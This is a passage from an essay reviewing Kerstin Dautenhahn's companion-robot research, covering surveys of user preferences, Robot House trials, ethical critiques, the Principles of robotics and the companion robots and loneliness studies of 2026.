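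Dautenhahn told the press that robots have to learn that people are individuals with their own preferences and cultural backgrounds. She wanted robots to treat humans "as human beings, and not like other robots", according to the South China Morning Post's *Rude robots need a lesson in manners* (2004). The columnist made fun of the idea but fairly objected that good manners are hard to define because they depend so much on the situation. A robot might have to deal with a Japanese woman in her eighties, a 20-year-old who talks in slang and someone who has just lost a relative. Dautenhahn thought it could take 20 years for robots to interact smoothly with people.

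A programmer could use answers from the 2005 study to set some reasonable defaults for such rules. When asked how a considerate robot should approach them, 56% of participants wanted it to move neither fast nor slowly. Most wanted it to come close, but only 4% wanted it very close. Seventy percent wanted it to give way to people, and 85% wanted it to pay attention to what they were doing.

It is harder to decide how a robot should offer help. Of the participants, 37% wanted the robot to try to find out whether they needed help, and 41% wanted it to wait quietly until it could tell. Either rule would bother many people, even in a group as uniform as this one. This is better evidence for personalization than anything in the 2004 paper, because people want opposite things in an ordinary situation.

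People's preferences may also change as they get used to robots. Participants with no experience of robots wanted more attention from the robot than experienced participants did, and were keener for it to find out whether they wanted help. If this effect is real, behaviour that suits a newcomer could become tiresome to the same person a year later.

### How much control people want

Only one of the 28 participants thought that a robot companion should not be controllable. This is hard to reconcile with Dautenhahn's suggestion in the 2004 paper that people might accept a robot with its own agenda, as they accept a dog. The wish for predictable behaviour fits that paper better, since she expected early socialization to give a robot a stable character. *In Good Company?*, a later Hertfordshire paper, also lists predictability among the things a companion robot needs, citing her 2007 definition.

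"Controllable" could mean that a robot stops when someone tells it to, as a well-trained dog does, or that it does nothing without an order and so has no agenda at all. Participants rated how controllable the robot should be, so their answers do not show which meaning they had in mind. Dautenhahn and colleagues took a middle position, writing that people should be able to instruct any device in their home, but that a device that needs constant supervision is no longer much help.

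They also suggested that people wanted control because robots were unfamiliar, in which case the wish would fade with experience. But in the group's later trials in a rented flat, people who got used to a robot over five weeks tended to prefer more control over it when something unexpected happened. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* suggests that workers in manufacturing, hospitality and care feel much the same about robots at work.

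Dag Sverre Syrdal, whose doctoral research Dautenhahn helped to supervise, sought to measure such expectations. In Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, people treat robots as appliances when they may need to treat them as equals, and the robots rise up. Isaac Asimov's laws are meant to prevent such an uprising through stricter control. In *The Impact of Social Expectations towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, Syrdal (2018) argued that the tension between equality and control also affects how people expect to deal with real robots.

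Syrdal developed a questionnaire about social roles and gave it to 400 visitors at an exhibition in the Science Gallery in Dublin. The answers fell along two main dimensions: how far people expected to deal with the robot as a social equal, and how much control they expected to have over it. An item about treating the robot like a pet was related to both, so Syrdal counted it as a third dimension. This makes some sense, because people often treat a dog as one of the family while deciding when it eats and where it sleeps.

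In 2004 Dautenhahn treated control as a single scale. If equality and control are separate, people can have both. Someone could want a robot that always obeys and still talk to it as an equal. A butler, by contrast, would combine a lot of control with rather little equality.

In one of Syrdal's experiments, participants who expected a robot to be more like a social equal preferred it to approach from the front, while those who saw it more as a tool preferred a less obtrusive angle. Syrdal then ran two longer studies, one with weekly sessions for two months and another with two sessions a week for six weeks. In both, participants' initial expectations affected how they rated their interactions with the robots throughout. A company that advertises a robot as a friend may therefore get different reviews from one that sells the same machine as an appliance, although Syrdal did not test this directly.

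### Wanting help and wanting company

Later studies of what people want from home robots mostly agree with the 2005 answers about usefulness. In research by Beer and colleagues, which Dautenhahn and colleagues described in 2015, participants cared mainly about whether a robot could reduce the work of maintaining a home. However, Dautenhahn and her co-authors also described a study that began with people's difficulties, drawing on earlier research and on focus groups with 41 elderly people, 40 professional carers and 32 informal carers in the Netherlands, Britain and France. The most serious threats to living independently were problems with mobility, self-care, and social contact and relationships.

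The two results are not directly comparable because the groups were different. But people asked what a robot should do may well think of the jobs they already associate with machines. A lonely person might say "vacuuming" to the first question and mention loneliness only in answer to the second. The low figures for a robot friend in 2005 therefore do not show that people have no use for a robot's company, particularly as the study included nobody over 55.

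*"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a more recent study of attitudes to five robots, also found that people most often judged them by their usefulness. They readily accepted the Roomba as a cleaner and saw Cozmo, a small toy robot, as something to entertain or teach children. Some also thought Paro, a robot seal, or Petit Qoobo could be useful for the pleasure they might give, through their looks and soft touch or by reminding people of pets they had enjoyed. The researchers did not think this practical attitude ruled out robots as pets, because people value real pets for practical reasons too. Respondents said that pets gave them a routine, exercise and emotional support, and helped to teach them responsibility. Paro could perhaps offer some of that emotional support, but it would not provide exercise because it does not need walking.

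## How the companion idea was tried, taken up and criticised

Researchers have cited Dautenhahn and colleagues' 2005 study of what people want from a robot far more often than Dautenhahn's 2004 paper on dogs. The University of Hertfordshire's research pages, which use figures from the Scopus database, list 450 citations for the 2005 study by May 2026 and 158 for the 2004 paper by November.

These totals include papers that mention her work only in passing. For example, *Sharing spaces, sharing lives*, by Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, cites the 2004 paper just to support a remark that interest in home robots is growing. Other papers cite her 2007 paper for its definition of a companion. The Budapest ethologists who borrowed dogs' signals engaged with her argument but mostly left out the critical period, which was central to it.

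The term "robot companion" also entered European research policy. In 2010 the European Commission opened a competition for ten-year research projects, and "Robot Companions for Citizens" was one of six candidates that received a year's funding from May 2011. In *Robot Companions For Citizens*, Prescott, Epton and colleagues expected people aged 65 or over to make up 30% of Europe's population by 2060, up from 17% in 2010. They wanted robots to help older people with chores, moving around and personal care. Like Dautenhahn, they thought a companion should recognise individuals, remember their life histories, learn from experience and respect social norms. However, they did not ask for anything like the laboratory upbringing she proposed for robots.

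Prescott and colleagues accepted that general-purpose household robots were some way off. In 2005, Mitsubishi had launched Wakamaru, a $14,500 home robot, but stopped production after three months because it sold poorly. The Commission eventually gave its ten-year funding to projects on graphene and the human brain.

Since then, the meaning of "companion" has moved closer to "friend". In *Human–Robot Companionship*, Ahmed, Buruk and Hamari (2024) reviewed 134 papers and defined companion robots as robots that aim to form emotional connections with people while also helping with particular tasks. By Dautenhahn's definition, a robot butler could be a companion even if nobody was fond of it, but it would hardly fit theirs. They also found that most studies used robots resembling people or animals, and few made use of a robot's ability to move around. Much of the research on "companion robots"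 is therefore about something rather different from what Dautenhahn proposed.

### The standard Dautenhahn set in 2007

In her 2007 methodology paper, Dautenhahn noted that research groups rarely reproduced each other's results. She stressed that robots are not people, so findings about how people treat each other may not apply to robots. She also wanted researchers to show that a robot added value compared with a person, an animal, a toy or a computer.

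A companion robot's added value is hard to show. If a woman feels less lonely after a month with a robotic seal, a researcher still has to find out whether a cat, a soft toy or a weekly visitor would have helped as much. Few trials have made such comparisons, and the trials at Hertfordshire mostly compared one robot with another.

### Trials in the Robot House

The Hertfordshire group knew early on that its laboratory studies had limits. In the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Robot Companions* (2005), Walters, Woods, Koay and Dautenhahn wrote that volunteers knew the simulated living room wasn't real and had probably felt watched. They thought it would be better to run such studies in people's homes and follow the same people over time.

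Dautenhahn and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they had learned from Cogniron to move out of the laboratory and stop relying on Wizard-of-Oz studies. The university acquired a house in an ordinary neighbourhood near the campus, known as the Robot House, and fitted it with sensors that the robots used to detect what people were doing. In LIREC, the next European project, the researchers focused on robots that could give social help without a hidden operator. In ACCOMPANY, which followed, users could teach a robot new behaviours and routines, and elderly people and their carers evaluated it in three countries. ACCOMPANY came closest to the last phase of the 2004 proposal, in which a robot adapts to its household.

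For one long-term study in the Robot House, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues recruited eight people aged 21 to 32 through the university's intranet. Each came twice a week for nine sessions and played the part of someone who lived there. An artificial agent reminded them of things they had planned to do and alerted them when the doorbell rang or the toast was ready. The agent could move between two robots of the same design, one mobile and one stationary.

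Participants then rated how close they felt to each robot on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the mobile robot 3.75 and the stationary one 3.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. When asked directly which robot they felt closer to, they leaned towards the mobile one, and this result was significant. They also found the mobile robot more likeable, at 4.38 against 3.93 out of 5, but no more intelligent or safe. Some said it seemed to share in what they were doing when it followed them around, although they conceded this had no practical benefit.

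This is weak evidence, because the study had only eight participants and two of its seven comparisons reached significance. The robots also had different functions, since the mobile one carried objects and the stationary one handled video calls. Still, the result raises a problem for a lifelong companion. Participants were supposedly dealing with a single agent, yet they felt closer to it in one body than in the other. A robot's hardware will probably wear out long before its owner dies, and the owner might not accept the same personality in a new machine.

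None of these trials tested anything close to a lifelong companion. The eight participants went home after each session, and the designers had written the robots' social behaviour, so the robots had no upbringing of the kind Dautenhahn described. Gross's robots stayed in people's homes in Erfurt, but only for a week at a time.

### What the critics objected to

Most critics have asked whether anyone should build companion robots, and have said less about Dautenhahn's plan for raising them. In a one-page paper at the 2005 symposium, which Dautenhahn co-chaired, Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex observed that principles of user-centred design generally assume the designer is making a tool. The designer of a companion or carer also has to decide what sort of interaction is appropriate, and can force that view on users.

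Whitby added, citing the sociologist Sherry Turkle, that people adapt to technology far more than it adapts to them. He expected this to be especially noticeable in the care of children and the elderly. Whitby cited none of Dautenhahn's papers, but her plan for personalization partly addresses his point. It requires the robot to adapt to the family, although the makers would still choose its basic personality.

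Jutta Weber of the University of Vienna discussed Dautenhahn's work at the symposium, mainly a 1997 paper that Dautenhahn wrote with Thomas Christaller. It described social knowledge as something people reconstruct as they remember past events and apply them to new situations, not as a store of rules. Weber contrasted this with robots that have a few fixed emotions, personality types and stereotyped signals, which are easier to program. She questioned whether researchers could combine the two approaches coherently. If social intelligence develops through a body's own interactions, robots might develop their own kind of social life, and imitating people might not help.

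Weber's question is worth asking about robotiquette. A programmer who uses questionnaire answers to set how fast a robot approaches people is writing a fixed rule. The robot may adjust that rule later, but it hasn't learned its manners in the way Dautenhahn and Christaller had in mind.

Turkle objected to "relational artifacts", robots designed to encourage people to form a relationship with them. According to Dautenhahn and colleagues, she argued that such interaction is not authentic, and that people may come to prefer it because robots are easy, predictable and non-judgemental. In 2012, Amanda and Noel Sharkey warned that using robots in elderly care could mean that old people are deceived, treated like children and given less human contact.

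Turkle and the Sharkeys wrote about broad classes of robot, and their objections don't depend on whether a robot is raised like a dog. Turkle's objection barely applies to a plain machine that fetches things and stays out of the way, which could meet Dautenhahn's 2007 definition without anyone forming a bond with it. The loss of human contact is still a problem, though. If a robot brings an old man his lunch, no person has to, and he may lose his only conversation of the day.

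### The care-home interviews

Dautenhahn, Campbell and Syrdal replied to these objections in their 2015 paper on care homes. Residents and staff at a home in Britain had watched a play about a household that gets a companion robot. Three months later, an interviewer spoke to three residents with learning or physical disabilities, and then to three experienced nurses.

One resident mainly wanted emotional support from a robot that would "give me a boost". The residents' other wishes included a robot that would dance, chat and nod to show it had heard. Two residents wanted help with tasks such as tidying a room or combing hair. All three nurses thought a robot could help with physical and psychological care, and that conversation would be useful when staff were busy, but they still preferred human colleagues.

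Six short interviews cannot establish what people in care homes want, particularly as the participants had seen a robot in a play but not lived with one. Still, the residents' wishes contrast usefully with the 2005 study, in which few of the university's staff and students wanted a robot friend. People with plenty of company may not be the best judges of whether a robot's company is worth having.

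The paper's main argument is based on conditions in care homes. Residents are strangers who have to live together, and illness, disability or language may make conversation difficult. Staff are often short of time, and some may not enjoy talking to a person with dementia who repeats the same things. Dautenhahn and her co-authors granted that interaction with a robot is "mechanical" and lacks the depth of human contact, and that no existing robot could replace a comforting word or someone stroking a resident's hair. They did not want robots to replace carers. But they thought a robot could make residents with very little human contact less lonely, either directly or by giving people something to talk about.

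This seems right for a resident who would otherwise sit alone all afternoon. But how much human contact residents get depends partly on how many staff the home employs. A manager who has bought a robot to keep residents company may feel less pressure to hire another carer, so the Sharkeys' worry could come true even if the robot's designers never intended it.

The argument also compares a robot with having no company, which is an easier test than the one Dautenhahn set in 2007. By her own standard, a robot should have to do better than the chickens described in the paper, which a care home introduced and which were popular with both residents and staff.

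### Robots as tools

Dautenhahn also helped write rules that address some of these objections. In September 2010 she took part in a meeting organised by two British research councils, where researchers from technology, law, the arts and social sciences drafted five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. The text went online in 2011 and was formally published as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). Dautenhahn and Whitby are among its 14 authors.

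The principles describe robots as "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools", and make people responsible for whatever robots do. The fourth principle says that designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Boden and colleagues accepted that robot toys could give "a form of companionship" to people who can't keep a pet. They worried that once an owner became attached to a robot, its manufacturer could claim that it had needs which cost money. They did not object to a robot seeming intelligent, as long as its owner could find out what it really was.

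Dautenhahn's 2007 definition fits these principles well, since a tool can do useful tasks in an acceptable manner. Her 2004 paper fits them less well, because in it she had hoped that socialized robots would get along with people voluntarily, whereas the principles make designers and users responsible for good behaviour. Boden and colleagues also considered whether the law should treat robots more like dogs or more like cars. They preferred the car because people harmed by a robot would need to know whom to hold responsible, and in Britain cars have a registered keeper while dogs need no registered owner. A family could still live with a robot as it lives with a dog if the law treated the robot as a car, but the legal difference limits the comparison with dogs.

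Critics found the principles too simple. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) called the fourth a step in the right direction but wanted a more detailed account of deception, since researchers disagree about what counts. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott cited Sparrow and Sparrow's view that any use of a robot as a companion is deceptive. He also questioned whether people would see a robot as a tool even if its workings were transparent. His doubt is reasonable, because people get attached even to robot vacuum cleaners, which are plainly tools.

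Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, defend relationships with robots on the grounds that people already value many unequal relationships, including those with pets. A dog is not its owner's equal and does not share the owner's values, yet people often regard dogs as model friends. This comparison claims less than Dautenhahn's because it requires no theory of how puppies develop. But it leaves out the important difference that a dog presumably feels something for its owner. Prescott and Robillard also accept that intense emotional relationships with robots carry more ethical risk than brief, practical ones.

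### Companion robots in 2026

Companies now sell, or take advance orders for, several home robots, most of which are meant either to do chores or to provide company. Morgan (2026), in *Forget the LG CLOiD*, describes Isaac 1, an $8,000 robot from Weave Robotics that folds laundry. Edwards (2026), in *I want this droid butler*, describes the "characterful" Voxel Series-1, which is designed to tidy, fetch things and water plants. If it works as advertised, it would come fairly close to the butler that Dautenhahn and her colleagues suggested as a model in 2005. Chinese companies are also turning to the home market, and China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) presents a robot 88 centimetres tall as a possible "family member".

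Other companies are selling robots as a source of affection. UBTech launched its U1 series of lifelike humanoids for companionship and emotional support on 30 June 2026. The most expensive version costs 990,000 yuan, about $137,000, and only adults may buy or use the robots, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026). AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a promise that the robot "will love you unconditionally". In the United States, MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026) reports that Realbotix is taking orders for tabletop humanoids at under $12,000, with a subscription for interaction and the first limited deliveries due in 2027.

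The fourth principle applies fairly directly to these products. A promise of unconditional love encourages buyers to believe in feelings that the robot has not been shown to have, and the buyers most likely to respond may be lonely. A subscription also gives a company a reason to keep its customers attached. This doesn't prove that either company exploits anyone, but it is close to what Boden and colleagues worried about.

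Robots seem to reduce loneliness somewhat, at least for a while. In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,083 older people and found a statistically significant fall in loneliness. The fall was larger among people in institutions than among those living at home, which supports Dautenhahn's argument about places where human contact is scarce. Some of the studies had no control group, but those that did showed a larger effect. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash also counted voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa as social robots.

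*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Japan with 68 people who lived alone and had an average age of 82. Half of them had a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, at home for four weeks. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, the robot group's scores fell by 3.1 points more than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.9. When planning the trial, the researchers had taken 7 points as a meaningful difference.

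Human operators, working in shifts day and night, wrote the robot's replies to participants. The control group received nothing, so participants may have felt less lonely because a person was paying attention to them, and a telephone service with the same operators might have worked as well. The trial is better evidence for a robot as a social mediator, one of the roles on Dautenhahn's 2003 list, than for a robot as a companion in its own right.

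There is still little research on added value. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a 2026 meta-analysis, suggests that robots with bodies may reduce loneliness somewhat more than conversational programs without them, but the comparison was exploratory. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* found both positive and null results for robots. It describes interviews in London and Osaka about a companion robot that used a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The interviewees saw some value in the robot's company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact.

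The novelty effect remains a problem, though better conversation may help. Xu and Li (2026) gave 20 students a desktop robot called Eilik for a week and asked them to keep diaries. Eilik responds to touch with a fixed set of expressions and movements, and most participants lost interest as its behaviour became predictable. Some still liked having it nearby while they worked, and several enjoyed it again when they showed it to friends.

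One student complained that Eilik was "a blank slate" whenever it was switched back on, so affection shown one day made no difference the next. This gives some support to Dautenhahn's view that a companion should have a history with its owner. It also complicates her claim that people want a predictable personality. They may want to be sure that a robot will never block the stairs, for instance, and still hope it will say something new at breakfast.

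Dautenhahn moved to the University of Waterloo in 2018 and continues to work on companion robots there. A later university description of her research keeps the two parts of her 2007 definition and adds that companion robots should be "trustworthy". She has also become more explicit about restraint, saying "Just because you can build something, doesn't mean you should" in *Is a robot a social being?*, an undated university article about her laboratory.
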